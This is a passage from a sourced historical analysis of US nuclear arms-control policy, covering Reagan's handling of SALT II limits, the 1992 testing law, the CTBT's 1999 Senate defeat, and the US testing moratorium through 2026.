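The Soviet Union was also accused of having too many delivery vehicles. In 1985 the United States counted 2,514, ten more than the 2,504 the Soviet Union had declared in 1979. Holmes put the excess at 250 or more because he measured against the treaty's final ceiling of 2,250. The excess of ten seems the better measure of interim restraint, because the treaty never entered into force and the Soviet Union was therefore never legally obliged to reduce to that ceiling. American officials also often used the 1979 level as the baseline. By March 1986, according to Kenneth Adelman, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the excess had grown to about the number of launchers that two Poseidon submarines carry, which is 32.

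Reagan's public case also included a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The radar dispute concerned the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the 1972 agreement on missile defenses, which both countries had ratified. U.S. officials said the radar's location and orientation broke that treaty, and Soviet officials said the radar was for tracking objects in space. Shultz conceded in 1985 that the radar was not directly connected to interim restraint, although he thought it was the violation that struck people most strongly.

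No neutral body ruled on these complaints. The two countries discussed complaints in the Standing Consultative Commission, which they had set up under SALT I, but Washington did not raise all of its charges there. *Memorandum From William Wright, Robert Linhard, and Sven Kraemer* mentions a charge about a submarine missile that the administration had reported to Congress but not to the Soviets, to protect intelligence sources.

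The Christian Science Monitor's *Understanding the forces behind the SALT II controversy* came closest to an outside assessment. It described the numerical limits as the most important part of the agreement and said that the Soviet Union had complied with them, but also listed the American charge about delivery vehicles. Reagan's own staff privately agreed about the MIRV limits. In April 1986 John Poindexter, who had succeeded McFarlane as national security adviser, told Reagan in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Poindexter)* that the Soviets had exceeded the limit on delivery vehicles but were still dismantling MIRVed systems to make room for new ones, in accordance with SALT procedures. This concession is good evidence because he made it in a secret paper that otherwise accused Moscow of major violations. The SS-25 charge was probably the strongest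 against the Soviet Union, but it does not show that Moscow ignored the ceilings.

### What the two countries dismantled

At the June 1985 meeting, Reagan asked how to explain that the Soviets had dismantled 755 systems and the United States 294. Vessey replied that the United States had adopted MIRVs first, so the Soviet Union had more old single-warhead missiles to replace with modern ones. Weinberger added that future dismantling under SALT would fall more heavily on the United States.

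Two other counts give different totals, but in both the Soviet Union dismantled more than the United States. In November 1986 an aide to Senator Dale Bumpers, an Arkansas Democrat who supported the limits, said the Soviet Union had dismantled more than 500 missiles and bombers and the United States 48, according to the Los Angeles Times article *B-52 Deployment Breaks SALT Pact*. The Christian Science Monitor, counting from the early 1970s, reported that the Soviet Union had dismantled more than 1,000 missiles and 14 submarines, while the United States had scrapped eight Polaris submarines and one Poseidon and was retiring its Titan missiles. The counts cover different periods, and neither shows how many weapons each country would have scrapped anyway.

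Holmes predicted the opposite for the years to come. He expected that full compliance would require the United States to give up between 1,320 and 2,240 MIRVed warheads by 1991, and the Soviet Union about 558 missiles. He was comparing warheads with missiles, and at ten warheads per Poseidon missile, the United States would lose 132 to 224 missiles, less than half the Soviet number. But only 112 of the Soviet missiles would have been MIRVed, so he had a point about the quality of the weapons each side would give up.

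### Two more submarines, May 1986

The Nevada's sea trials reopened the question of whether to stay within SALT II's ceilings. Weinberger proposed to keep two Poseidon submarines that the Navy would otherwise have to dismantle, and to put 50 stored Minuteman III missiles, each with three warheads, into silos that held single-warhead missiles. Both steps would break the ceilings.

Keeping the submarines was a weak reason to stop observing the treaty. In a March memorandum, Poindexter told Reagan that each would need a 27-month overhaul costing $167 million and might then serve for only three more years. At a meeting on March 25, recorded in the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Planning Group Meeting*, Deputy Secretary of State John Whitehead said the missile swap would add only 100 warheads to an inventory of 7,000 and would give Moscow an excuse to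 observe no limits at all. Adelman worried about credibility. He said the administration had to act because it had publicized the violations, and that the longer it observed the treaty, the more it became Reagan's treaty instead of Carter's.

Reagan thought keeping the old submarines might be "shooting ourselves in the foot", but he liked the idea of using missiles that were already in storage. He also complained that the Soviets did not destroy their weapons, although he had cited the figure of 755 himself nine months earlier. Admiral William Crowe, Vessey's successor, again called the decision a political judgment.

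By April two former critics of the treaty disagreed about its numerical limits. Nitze and the State Department wanted to stay within them, while Edward Rowny wanted to exceed them. The CIA's *DCI Talking Points* (1986), Casey's notes for an April 16 meeting, suggest ending the obligation "without tearing up the Treaty". The United States would declare itself free to do whatever its security required as long as Soviet violations continued.

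Outside the administration, support for restraint was broader than support for the treaty had been. Fifty-three senators asked Reagan to keep to both SALT agreements through 1986, while 34 others backed a military response to Soviet violations. The 53 were a majority but 14 short of the 67 votes needed to approve a treaty in a full Senate. British Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher also wrote to urge continued restraint, calling the existing policy "an important act of statesmanship".

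Poindexter recommended scrapping the two submarines and giving notice that the United States would break the 1,320 ceiling in November. He warned that abandoning the limits without a strong military reason would make it much harder to get help from Congress and the allies, and he expected to have better military and economic arguments for doing so by November. The delay formally gave Moscow another chance. But Reagan had already called the SS-25 violation irreversible. In *Memorandum From the Vice President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Gregg)*, Gregg and Watson told Vice President Bush that the Soviets would find it very difficult, if not impossible, to return to compliance, and that they considered the American breach "a foregone conclusion".

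Reagan announced the decision on May 27, 1986. The Navy would dismantle the two submarines, but the United States would from then on base its forces on the Soviet threat rather than on SALT standards. It would stay "technically" within SALT II until the 131st bomber was ready. The White House denied that it was scrapping the submarines to comply with the treaty. Its spokesman called this an economic and military decision, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Reagan Warns Soviets on SALT II Compliance*. In practice, Reagan's decision had the same effect as extending the pledge for six months.

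### The promise that replaced the ceilings

In the same statement, Reagan made a looser promise that, if the threat did not change significantly, the United States would not deploy more strategic delivery vehicles than the Soviet Union, or more warheads on strategic ballistic missiles. The promise did not cover the bombs and cruise missiles carried by bombers, where the United States was well ahead. It also left room for more missile warheads, since Arkin and colleagues' figures imply about 7,900 on deployed American missiles in early 1986, while Reagan put the Soviet total at over 9,000.

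When a promise limits US forces relative to Soviet forces, the limit rises as Soviet forces grow. If Moscow had added 3,000 missile warheads, the United States could have added 3,000 too without breaking that promise.

The Soviet Union asked for a special session of the Standing Consultative Commission, which met in July. American officials repeated the promise there and invited Moscow to join in mutual restraint. According to Reagan's later directive, the Soviet response was negative.

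That autumn officials studied firmer replacements, including a one-time cut of 500 missile warheads on each side. *Memorandum From Sven Kraemer and Robert Linhard* gave Poindexter the results. The study strongly favored a unilateral statement over a new agreement with Moscow, partly because the United States could change a statement more easily and Congress would have less ground to claim that it had to consent. The Joint Chiefs judged all the options militarily sufficient, assuming that the new weapons arrived and the Soviets complied. Weinberger doubted those assumptions and wanted to keep the May promise, which was the least restrictive option.

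### The 131st bomber

In April, Poindexter had expected that no submarine would be due for retirement when the 131st bomber was ready. But in November he told Reagan that two more Poseidons, identical to the pair Reagan had scrapped because of cost, were about to begin overhauls at around $170 million each. Dismantling them instead, he said, would save about $300 million in all and keep the United States within SALT II. By the arithmetic above, it would also have made room for 32 more bombers.

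Reagan's advisers discussed this on November 25. According to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*, Weinberger said that the Navy had done no planning and could not dismantle the submarines for a year. He also said they were a different type from the earlier pair, a claim the note-taker marked as an error. Crowe argued that the submarines would serve at least six more years after an overhaul and that the military lacked enough weapons for its less protected targets. Poindexter had expected Shultz to defend the limits, but Shultz now agreed with Weinberger that SALT was behind them. Reagan said he had never liked SALT.

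Shultz wanted to know why the November submarines deserved an overhaul when the May ones had not. Crowe answered that this was not easy to explain. The exchange suggests that the administration could have stayed near the ceiling with little difficulty, possibly after briefly exceeding it, but chose not to.

Officials planned to present the bomber as the result of a decision already made. The memorandum drafted in Poindexter's name proposed a short Pentagon announcement instead of a White House statement, and a date before the NATO allies met that December. Technicians at Kelly Air Force Base in Texas fitted the aircraft for 12 cruise missiles, and on November 28 it flew to its operational base at Carswell. It carried no missiles, but the treaty counted bombers equipped to carry them.

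Every other NATO member had asked Washington to reconsider, and Britain, West Germany, Canada and the Netherlands publicly deplored the B-52 deployment. *B-52 Deployment Breaks SALT Pact*, a Los Angeles Times article, also quotes Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev calling it a "major mistake". In the following weeks, the Soviet press carried a general's denial that his country had violated SALT and an accusation that American MX deployments did. Translations of these items are in a collection held by DTIC, the Pentagon's technical information center.

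Sam Nunn, whose vote Carter had pursued in 1979, said the decision would give the Soviet Union a military advantage because the Soviets could produce missiles sooner. Les Aspin, the Democratic chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said Reagan wanted to placate conservatives angry about his secret arms sales to Iran. Reagan had announced the policy six months earlier, so the scandal cannot explain it, though it may have made a reversal less attractive.

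Congress had been preparing to make the limits law, but its leaders dropped the effort in October to avoid embarrassing Reagan before he met Gorbachev in Iceland. After the bomber landed, Bumpers predicted that Congress would force the United States back under the ceiling early in 1987, but Congress did not restore the SALT II regime. Joseph Biden, then a senator, and John Ritch, then a senior aide to the Foreign Relations Committee, wrote in *The Treaty Power* in 1989 that exceeding the limits had ended all constraints on strategic nuclear arms.

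### Whether the limits changed behavior

Reagan's main evidence against the limits was that Soviet missile warheads had increased from about 7,000 to over 9,000 since 1979, but SALT II permitted this growth. Over the same period, Soviet MIRVed launchers rose from about 750 to within a few of the 1,200 ceiling, and land-based ones rose from about 600 to nearly their ceiling of 820. Once the Soviet Union reached these ceilings, it dismantled MIRVed systems to make room for new ones. Without the treaty, it would have had little reason to stop at those numbers. The limits therefore did restrain Soviet forces, but only after they had grown to the high levels the treaty allowed.

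The number of weapons the limits prevented is harder to estimate. Bumpers cited a CIA estimate that without SALT the Soviet Union would have several thousand more warheads by the mid-1990s. The treaty's supporters also warned that Moscow could quickly add more than 6,000 warheads to its heavy missiles, which SALT II limited to ten each. The Soviets had about 300 of these missiles, so each would have had to carry about 30 warheads, which looks more like a technical maximum than a forecast. Casey believed that the Soviets had always built what they thought they needed, with or without SALT.

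Soviet forces kept growing after 1986, but the figures do not show a surge on that scale. Biden and Ritch estimated that about 40 percent more Soviet warheads targeted the United States at the end of Reagan's presidency than at its beginning. The number of Soviet missile warheads had already grown by nearly 30 percent between 1979 and 1986, according to Reagan's figures. The two estimates cover different years and weapons, so they can be compared only roughly. The CIA's forecast for the 1990s cannot be tested because the Cold War ended.

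The United States gave up little to stay within the limits. It had planned to retire the two Poseidon submarines it retired in 1986 anyway, and the Titan missiles and Polaris submarines were old. The clearest example of a submarine the Navy gave up because of the policy is the Sam Rayburn, which carried about 160 warheads, two percent of those on American missiles.

Leaving the limits did not change American missile forces much either. Mehuron's *Reductions in the US Strategic Nuclear Arsenal* lists the force that existed before the reductions under START I, signed in 1991. It had 550 MIRVed missiles on land, 12 Trident submarines with 24 missiles each, and 24 Poseidon submarines with 16 each. That makes 1,222 MIRVed launchers, only 22 above the SALT II ceiling. These missiles and the remaining single-warhead ones carried about 8,200 warheads, compared with about 7,900 in early 1986. Reagan's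 looser promise may have contributed, but money probably mattered more. Congress had limited the MX to 50 missiles in existing silos in 1985, and the Navy was still retiring Poseidons as new Tridents arrived.

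## How the test ban treaty was signed and then rejected, 1992 to 1999

The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons four years before it had a test ban treaty to sign, whereas it had signed SALT II before observing its limits. On September 23, 1992, it set off a device called Divider beneath the Nevada desert, its 1,054th and last nuclear test. Jill Hruby recalled in *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby commemorates the 30th anniversary of the Divider* (2022) that few people expected the halt to last.

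### The 1992 testing law

The Soviet Union had been the first to stop testing, holding its last test in October 1990 after protests in Kazakhstan had closed its main test site. A year later Mikhail Gorbachev declared a moratorium, and Boris Yeltsin extended it and asked the United States to do the same. France paused its tests in April 1992. The Congressional Research Service (2002) noted that the end of the Cold War had also reduced the need for improved warheads.

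On August 3, 1992, the Senate voted 68 to 26 to restrict American nuclear tests, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Testing Ban*. Republican Mark Hatfield and Democrats James Exon and George Mitchell sponsored the measure as an amendment to an energy spending bill, which President George H.W. Bush reluctantly signed on October 2.

The U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* reprints most of the law, which banned underground tests until July 1, 1993. After that, the law allowed up to 15 tests over about three years, with no more than five in any reporting period. The president first had to send Congress a plan and wait 90 days, during which Congress could block it. Most of the tests had to involve warheads fitted with modern safety features, such as an explosive that is hard to set off by accident. In each period, the president could use one of the tests to check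 another warhead's reliability if he certified that the test was vital to national security. He could also let Britain, which tested its weapons in Nevada, conduct one of the tests.

A separate clause, now in the U.S. Code's *Testing of nuclear weapons*, bans underground tests after September 30, 1996, "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date", in which case the prohibition "is lifted". China's last test was two months before the deadline, so it did not count, but India and Pakistan tested in May 1998. On the clause's plain wording, the legal ban ended then, 17 months before the Senate voted on the treaty, and is not restored if foreign tests stop.

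The present halt therefore rests on presidential policy, and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) calls it voluntary. A president who wanted to test would need money and, by the government's estimate, 24 to 36 months of preparation, but would not need Congress to repeal the 1992 ban. When Congress restated the clause in a defense bill in December 2025, The Washington Times (2025) reported that the bill would end the moratorium, although the wording was 33 years old.

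The ban might have lasted longer if the exception had been narrower. The League of Conservation Voters described the Senate's version as ending the ban only if the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, conducted a test. Under that wording, the Indian and Pakistani tests would not have ended it.

### From nine months to an open-ended halt

In the spring of 1993, with the first ban about to expire, the nuclear weapons laboratories asked Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary to approve all 15 tests. The physicist Frank von Hippel attended the meeting where they made their case and recalls in *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (2019) that he was skeptical. The only new safety feature the laboratories proposed was the safer explosive for submarine missile warheads, which the Navy did not want. The laboratories also did not seem to have specific worries about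 any warhead's reliability.

Sidney Drell, a physicist who had long advised the government, supported the tests because he thought the Senate would not approve a test ban without the laboratory directors' support, and that the directors would want the tests in return. O'Leary was unconvinced. The director of Sandia, one of the three laboratories, then told her in effect that they could agree with her if they received as much money for not testing as they had for testing.

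President Clinton sided with O'Leary against his secretaries of state and defense. On July 3, 1993, he extended the moratorium until at least September 1994, "as long as no other nation tests" (*The President's Radio Address*, 1993). China tested three months later. Clinton ordered the Energy Department to prepare for tests in 1994 but left the final decision open (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1993). He never ordered a test, although China tested seven more times by July 1996 and France tested six times. Like Reagan's pledge on SALT II, Clinton's promise was less conditional in practice than in wording.

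In January 1995 the administration extended the moratorium until a test ban treaty "enters into force", as national security adviser Anthony Lake put it in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Clinton Softens Stance On Nuclear Testing Ban*. Officials hoped to finish the treaty by autumn 1996. The treaty has never entered into force, so the extension had no end date.

### Maintaining warheads without tests

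The Sandia director's offer led to the Stockpile Stewardship Program, which maintains warheads without exploding them. Each year technicians take apart a sample of warheads, look for deterioration and replace aging parts. Scientists simulate explosions on supercomputers and compare the results with laboratory experiments. Some of these experiments, called subcritical experiments, use conventional explosives to compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. Officials report to the president every year on whether each type of warhead is still safe and reliable.

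The White House guaranteed the Energy Department's weapons program at least $3.6 billion a year, and by 1999 stewardship was costing $4.5 billion. The most expensive project was a $3.5 billion laser facility at the Livermore laboratory. Some officials had considered the laboratory redundant after the Cold War, and von Hippel calls the facility a lifeline for it. The money therefore paid for the laboratories' cooperation as well as for research.

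On August 11, 1995, Clinton announced that he would seek a ban on all nuclear explosions, however small. He attached six conditions, called safeguards. The United States would fund stewardship, maintain its weapons laboratories, keep the ability to resume testing, and improve both its test monitoring and its wider intelligence on foreign nuclear programs. Under the sixth, Safeguard F, the president would "be prepared to withdraw" from the treaty and conduct tests if the secretaries of defense and energy could no longer certify a critical type of warhead.

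### What the treaty required

Diplomats negotiated the CTBT in Geneva from January 1994 to August 1996. Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had set the 1996 deadline when they made that treaty permanent in 1995. India blocked the final text in Geneva, so Australia took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. Clinton was the first leader to sign, on September 24, 1996.

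The treaty bans nuclear explosions but does not define them. The United States applies a zero-yield standard, which bans any explosion with a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, however small, but allows subcritical experiments. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright told senators that the nuclear powers had agreed on this reading during the negotiations (*Testimony of Dr. Madeline Albright, Secretary of State*, 1999). *U.S. Should Reject Ratification of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, a Heritage Foundation paper (Spring, 2011), objected that other states might not share this reading, since it is not in the text.

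The treaty provides for an International Monitoring System of 321 stations to detect nuclear explosions. Some stations record shock waves in the ground, some detect sound in the oceans or very low-frequency sound in the air, and others sample the air for radioactive material. In November 1996, the signatories created a commission to build the network before the treaty enters into force.

On-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty is in force, because the 51-member Executive Council that must approve them will not exist until then. The U.S. Senate's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* (1997), which contains the administration's explanation of the text, sets out the procedure. A member that suspects a test can request an inspection, and the council must act within 96 hours. Inspectors must reach the country within six days of the request. Approval takes 30 votes, so 22 members could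 block an inspection by voting no or abstaining.

The treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, so each of them has a veto. States that have ratified may hold conferences on how to speed up ratification, but they cannot waive the requirement. By October 1999, 41 of the 44 had signed and 26 had ratified. Once in force, the treaty has no expiry date, but a member can withdraw on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its supreme interests.

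### Two years without hearings, then twelve days

Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in September 1997. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to hold hearings until the administration submitted the Kyoto Protocol and changes to the ABM Treaty. Daryl Kimball, who directed a coalition that supported the test ban, argues in the Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong* that the White House did little to overcome Helms's refusal. It appointed nobody to coordinate the campaign, and it was preoccupied with NATO expansion, Clinton's impeachment and the air war against Yugoslavia.

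In July 1999 all 45 Democratic senators signed a letter asking for hearings. Helms refused again, and in September Byron Dorgan, a Democrat from North Dakota, threatened to hold up the Senate's business. Meanwhile, Republican Senator Jon Kyl and James Schlesinger, a former secretary of defense and of energy, were quietly lobbying undecided Republicans. By September 14, Kyl had counted 34 senators who had agreed to vote no, enough to defeat the treaty.

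The treaty's supporters did not know this. On September 22, Senate Democrats and the White House agreed to propose a nonbinding resolution calling for a vote by the end of March 2000. They discussed whether Majority Leader Trent Lott might respond by calling a vote at short notice, but thought it unlikely.

A week later Lott offered ten hours of debate and a vote by October 7. On October 1 the Democrats accepted somewhat better terms, with 18 hours of debate, one amendment for each side and a vote as early as October 12. They feared that the treaty would otherwise wait until at least the middle of 2001. Joseph Biden said that if the treaty was going to die, the world should at least know who had killed it.

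Within days both sides were trying to postpone the vote. The Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium* gives the fullest account of these efforts. Lott would agree to a delay if Clinton asked for it and promised not to bring the treaty up again during his presidency. Clinton asked for the delay but did not make the promise. On October 12, Democratic leader Tom Daschle offered not to seek a vote before 2001 except in "extraordinary circumstances", and Lott tentatively agreed.

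But the Senate had adopted the schedule by unanimous consent, so any senator could stop a change. Helms, Kyl and a few other conservatives said they would object. One of them, Bob Smith of New Hampshire, argued that a delay would let the White House claim it had saved the treaty. Helms also said, in a speech in the Congressional Record (1999), that customary international law would bind the United States to the treaty's terms unless the Senate explicitly rejected it. Daschle had told the Senate earlier that day that only the president could end a signatory's obligations.

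A simple majority could still have prevented the vote on the treaty. The Senate had set the treaty aside to pass a farm spending bill and had to approve a motion to return to it. Sixty-two senators, including at least 17 who were not Democrats, had signed a letter favoring postponement. But all 55 senators who were not Democrats voted for the motion, and all 45 Democrats voted against it. If five of the 55 had switched, the vote would have tied and the motion would have failed.

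The Senate rejected the treaty on October 13 by 51 votes to 48. Forty-four Democrats and four Republicans (John Chafee, James Jeffords, Gordon Smith and Arlen Specter) voted for it. Robert Byrd, a Democrat angry at Lott's handling of the debate, voted "present". The treaty was 19 votes short of the 67 it needed.

### The case against the treaty

Opponents argued first that nobody could verify a zero-yield ban. In a letter that Helms put in the Congressional Record, former Secretary of State Henry Kissinger wrote that almost all experts considered tests below a certain size undetectable, and that a country could take technical steps to hide larger ones. Opponents said a country that obeyed the ban would fall behind one that cheated, which Paul Robinson, the director of Sandia, called "an intolerable disadvantage". Kissinger also doubted that other countries would respond effectively to a violation.

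Supporters conceded that monitors would miss the smallest explosions but said these had little military use. According to Kimball, a country cannot properly assess a two-stage thermonuclear weapon, the most powerful kind, with tests below a few hundred tons of explosive force, and sensors could detect explosions of about one ton. The one-ton figure seems optimistic for worldwide coverage, but his argument would hold even if the threshold were 100 tons. It is weaker for simpler weapons, since Robinson testified that explosions below a kiloton could help with certain designs. But the United States had already given up such tests. Rejecting the treaty would not remove the disadvantage Robinson described unless the United States also resumed testing, and it would leave other states free to test openly.

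The dispute over reliability was harder for senators to judge. Schlesinger testified that confidence in aging warheads would inevitably decline without tests, and that stewardship would not be fully operational for another ten years. The Heritage Foundation's *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power?* had argued in 1995 that a test ban amounted to unilateral nuclear disarmament. Lott and Kyl cited a 1987 Livermore report finding that a third of the warhead designs introduced since 1958 had needed tests after deployment to resolve problems. In three-quarters of those cases, or about a quarter of all the designs, the laboratories had discovered the problem only because they were still testing.

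Kimball answered with a 1996 study by the three laboratories. Of some 830 defects found between 1958 and 1993, nuclear tests had revealed at most eight, or less than one percent. Only one of 387 tests since 1970 had detected a flaw caused by aging. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because one counts designs and the other individual defects. The later study is more relevant to the stockpile of 1999, because nearly all the defects revealed by tests were in older weapons the military had since retired. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had worked on nuclear weapons, testified that technicians could keep remanufacturing proven warheads to their original specifications.

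The laboratory directors' statements helped both sides. On October 7 they told senators that stewardship was not guaranteed to succeed. The next day they wrote that they were confident it would maintain the deterrent without tests if the government fully supported it. Opponents quoted the first statement and supporters the second. As Kimball points out, the directors had an incentive to stress the uncertainty because their budgets depended on it. The directors' later record favors the supporters, because by 2019 the annual reviews had still found no need to test.

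Opponents thought the treaty's permanence made both problems worse, because a country might accept some doubt about its warheads for ten years but not indefinitely. Helms noted that no earlier president had sought a ban that was both permanent and zero-yield, and the administration's negotiator confirmed this. Supporters pointed to the withdrawal clause and Safeguard F, but Kissinger thought the right to withdraw was "more theoretical than practical", because a president would hesitate to abandon a treaty with so many members.

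Herb Kohl, a Wisconsin Democrat, replied that if senators were willing to reject the treaty despite world opinion, that opinion would hardly stop the country from leaving it. His reply does not fully answer Kissinger, who worried about future presidents rather than the senators of 1999. Safeguard F also required only that a president be prepared to withdraw.

### Why the treaty lost

Spring regards the vote as the Senate's considered judgment, arguing that the treaty's supporters had demanded action, that any one of them could have blocked the schedule, and that their opponents had the better arguments. Some prominent critics fit this account. Kissinger had asked for a postponement and came out against the treaty only when that failed. Richard Lugar, a Republican specialist in foreign policy, disliked the rushed debate but gave detailed reasons for voting no.

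Kimball attributes the defeat mainly to miscalculation, partisanship and Clinton's failure to campaign for the treaty until it was too late. Clinton called the defeat "partisan politics of the worst kind". The strongest evidence for this account is that Kyl's 34 senators had committed themselves three weeks before the October hearings. Even Lugar complained that many senators knew little about the treaty.

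The two parties also measured the debate differently. Daschle counted 23 days of Foreign Relations Committee hearings on an earlier treaty on intermediate-range missiles and 19 on START I, compared with one on the CTBT. Helms counted 22 scheduled hours of floor debate, compared with nine and a half for START I, and noted that other committees had held six hearings. His figures rebut the complaint that senators had no time to speak, but they do not show that senators had time to learn about the treaty before committing themselves.

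There was also little bargaining. Carter had negotiated with Sam Nunn over the defense budget to win his vote for SALT II. Clinton made his main concessions to the weapons laboratories, years before the vote, and their directors gave him only qualified support. Drell's warning in 1993 had been partly right. According to Kimball, nobody negotiated with undecided senators over the safeguards or other conditions, and the October schedule left almost no time to do so.

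The treaty would probably have failed in 1999 whenever the vote was held, because Kyl had enough votes to defeat it before Lott scheduled one. Kimball accepts that nobody can know whether better preparation would have changed the result. Objections to the treaty's substance explain why 67 votes were so hard to reach, but not why the Senate voted at all when 62 members preferred to wait. The Senate rejected the treaty, which it might otherwise have shelved, because Democrats miscalculated in September, a few conservatives refused to compromise, and Republicans stayed united on the procedural vote.

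### Republicans who wanted the moratorium to continue

Many of the senators who voted no did not want to resume testing. Two days after the vote, the U.S. Department of State's *Congressional Report* (1999) described a consensus among Senate Republicans for keeping the moratorium. Thad Cochran of Mississippi said, "We should continue our moratorium on testing." John Warner, the chairman of the Armed Services Committee, saw "no technical urgency" to test and proposed a commission to make the treaty acceptable. Chuck Hagel and Joseph Lieberman, a Democrat, promised to look for changes that could win enough votes.

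"Consensus" may be too strong a word. The department was writing for foreign readers the administration wanted to reassure. Of the senators it quoted, only Cochran explicitly endorsed the moratorium, and James Inhofe of Oklahoma had told the Senate just before the vote that testing was necessary. But Kohl said in the same debate that no major presidential candidate was prepared to end the moratorium, and George W. Bush, the leading Republican contender, supported the moratorium but opposed the treaty.

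These positions were compatible because a moratorium avoided the opponents' objection to permanence. A president could end a moratorium as soon as a warhead developed a serious problem, without giving six months' notice or persuading other countries that the nation's supreme interests were at stake.

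## The testing moratorium after the Senate vote, 1999 to 2026

On November 2, 1999, less than three weeks after the Senate rejected the CTBT, Majority Leader Trent Lott claimed that the vote "serves to release the United States from any possible obligation" as a signatory. The Clinton administration kept saying that the United States remained committed to the treaty's terms. This angered some Republicans, who thought they had killed the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia, China Continue to Support CTBT*.

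Lott's claim fits Article 18 poorly, because Clinton still wanted the United States to join the treaty. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright set up a task force to work on senators' objections, and her arms control chief, John Holum, called the vote "a detour rather than a reversal". Disarmament Diplomacy's *Aftermath Of US Senate CTBT Rejection* (1999), which collected these reactions, also reported a Pew survey from the week after the vote, in which only 49 percent of respondents knew what the Senate had decided.

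### A signature that nobody renounced

The legal position became less clear under George W. Bush, who opposed the treaty and did not seek its ratification. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice confirmed the administration's opposition in a 2008 letter to Jon Kyl, the senator who had organized the votes against the treaty in 1999. But the administration never notified the United Nations that the United States did not intend to become a party, as it had done for the Rome Statute, and it never said publicly that it was free to test.

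Michael Krepon of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, wrote in 2016 that the Bush administration had secretly tried to establish grounds for shedding the duty. He thought it kept quiet because an open renunciation would have caused protests at home and abroad. It also had no plans to test and did not want to encourage other countries to do so.

Barack Obama promised in 2009 to pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively", but he never had the votes. In 2016 he turned to the United Nations. On September 15 the five permanent members of the Security Council (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) declared that a nuclear test would defeat the object and purpose of the CTBT. In 2000 the lawyer Sean Murphy had found it unclear whether a signatory's duty not to defeat that purpose included refraining from tests. Later in September 2016 the Security Council recognized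 the five governments' statement in Resolution 2310, which also urged ratification by the eight states still needed for the treaty to enter into force. Forty-two states sponsored the resolution, according to the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026), a joint statement by disarmament groups.

Before the Council voted, Marco Rubio and 32 other Republican senators wrote to Obama opposing the plan, and the Foreign Relations Committee held its first hearing on the treaty in 17 years. Rubio argued that if a signature created duties, a president could bind the country by signing anything, whether or not Congress agreed. This resembled Bradley's objection to the broad reading of Article 18. Senator Jim Risch went further and said he "absolutely" rejected customary international law.

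In Krepon's account, State Department lawyers seemed to accept that Bush's actions might have ended the American duty, but argued that Obama's support for the treaty had restored it. The senators replied that Obama could not overturn both Bush's decision and the 1999 vote. Article 18 does not say whether a lapsed duty can revive. If only formal notice ends the duty, as Bradley thought arguable, it never lapsed. If a plain statement of opposition is enough, it had probably ended by the time of Rice's letter. The United States did not test in either period, so the legal uncertainty had little effect on its conduct.

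The second Trump administration has not renounced the signature either, although it has come closer. In 2025 the United States was the only country to vote against the CTBT resolution in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. It explained its vote by saying that it "is not currently pursuing CTBT ratification" (quoted in Mukhatzhanova and Alvira 2026, *Nuclear Testing*). The word "currently" leaves open the possibility of joining later.

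### Different reasons for the same restraint

Presidents have kept the moratorium for different official reasons. Clinton tied it first to other countries' restraint and then to the CTBT's entry into force. The first Trump administration declined to resubmit the treaty to the Senate, but its 2018 review of nuclear policy promised not to resume testing "unless necessary to ensure the safety and effectiveness of the U.S. nuclear arsenal", according to James Lindsay's *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (Council on Foreign Relations). This promise depended on the condition of American warheads rather than on the treaty or what other countries did.

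Joseph Biden led the campaign for ratification in the Senate during the Clinton years, as his under secretary of state recalled in Jenkins (2022), *U.S. Remarks to the Conference on Facilitating the Entry Into Force*. As president he reaffirmed American support for the treaty but never pressed the Senate to reconsider it, because Republicans still opposed it. In practice, his testing policy was the same as his predecessor's. Presidents who disagreed about the treaty still backed the moratorium, partly because the weapons laboratories continued to certify warheads without tests.

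Funding for the International Monitoring System also survived, although opponents of the treaty twice threatened it. In the weeks after the 1999 vote, some questioned the $16 million for the network in a foreign aid bill. A White House spokesman replied that it would be "ludicrous" to reject the treaty and then stop watching for other countries' tests. In 2016 Rubio's group threatened to withhold the money, arguing that American sensors were better.

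Krepon called this argument half true. The American sensors were better, but their data were secret, and officials hesitated to release the data for fear of revealing what the sensors could detect. The international network shares its data with all member states, so a government accused of testing has more trouble dismissing the evidence as an American invention. Someone could oppose the treaty and still want this monitoring. Administrations of both parties have paid for the network, and an expert quoted in Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor thought they did so because it adds to American verification.

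The network has had money problems. In August 2026 the European Union expressed concern about a budget with no nominal growth and urged countries behind on their contributions to pay, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026).

### What the network has detected

By February 2026 the network's operator, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), had certified 307 of 337 planned facilities, according to its head, Robert Floyd (2026). The 337 facilities include laboratories as well as the 321 monitoring stations.

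North Korea is the only country known to have exploded a nuclear device this century. The network detected all six of its tests, from the smallest in 2006 to the most recent in September 2017. The data can also help to rebut false claims of nuclear testing. According to Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, in April 2026 Floyd rejected social media claims that two seismic events in Iran in late 2024 had been secret nuclear tests.

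The North Korean tests show that the network works. But North Korea announced its explosions and wanted others to know about them, so the tests do not show how well the network would detect small explosions that a country tried to hide.

### Russia takes back its ratification

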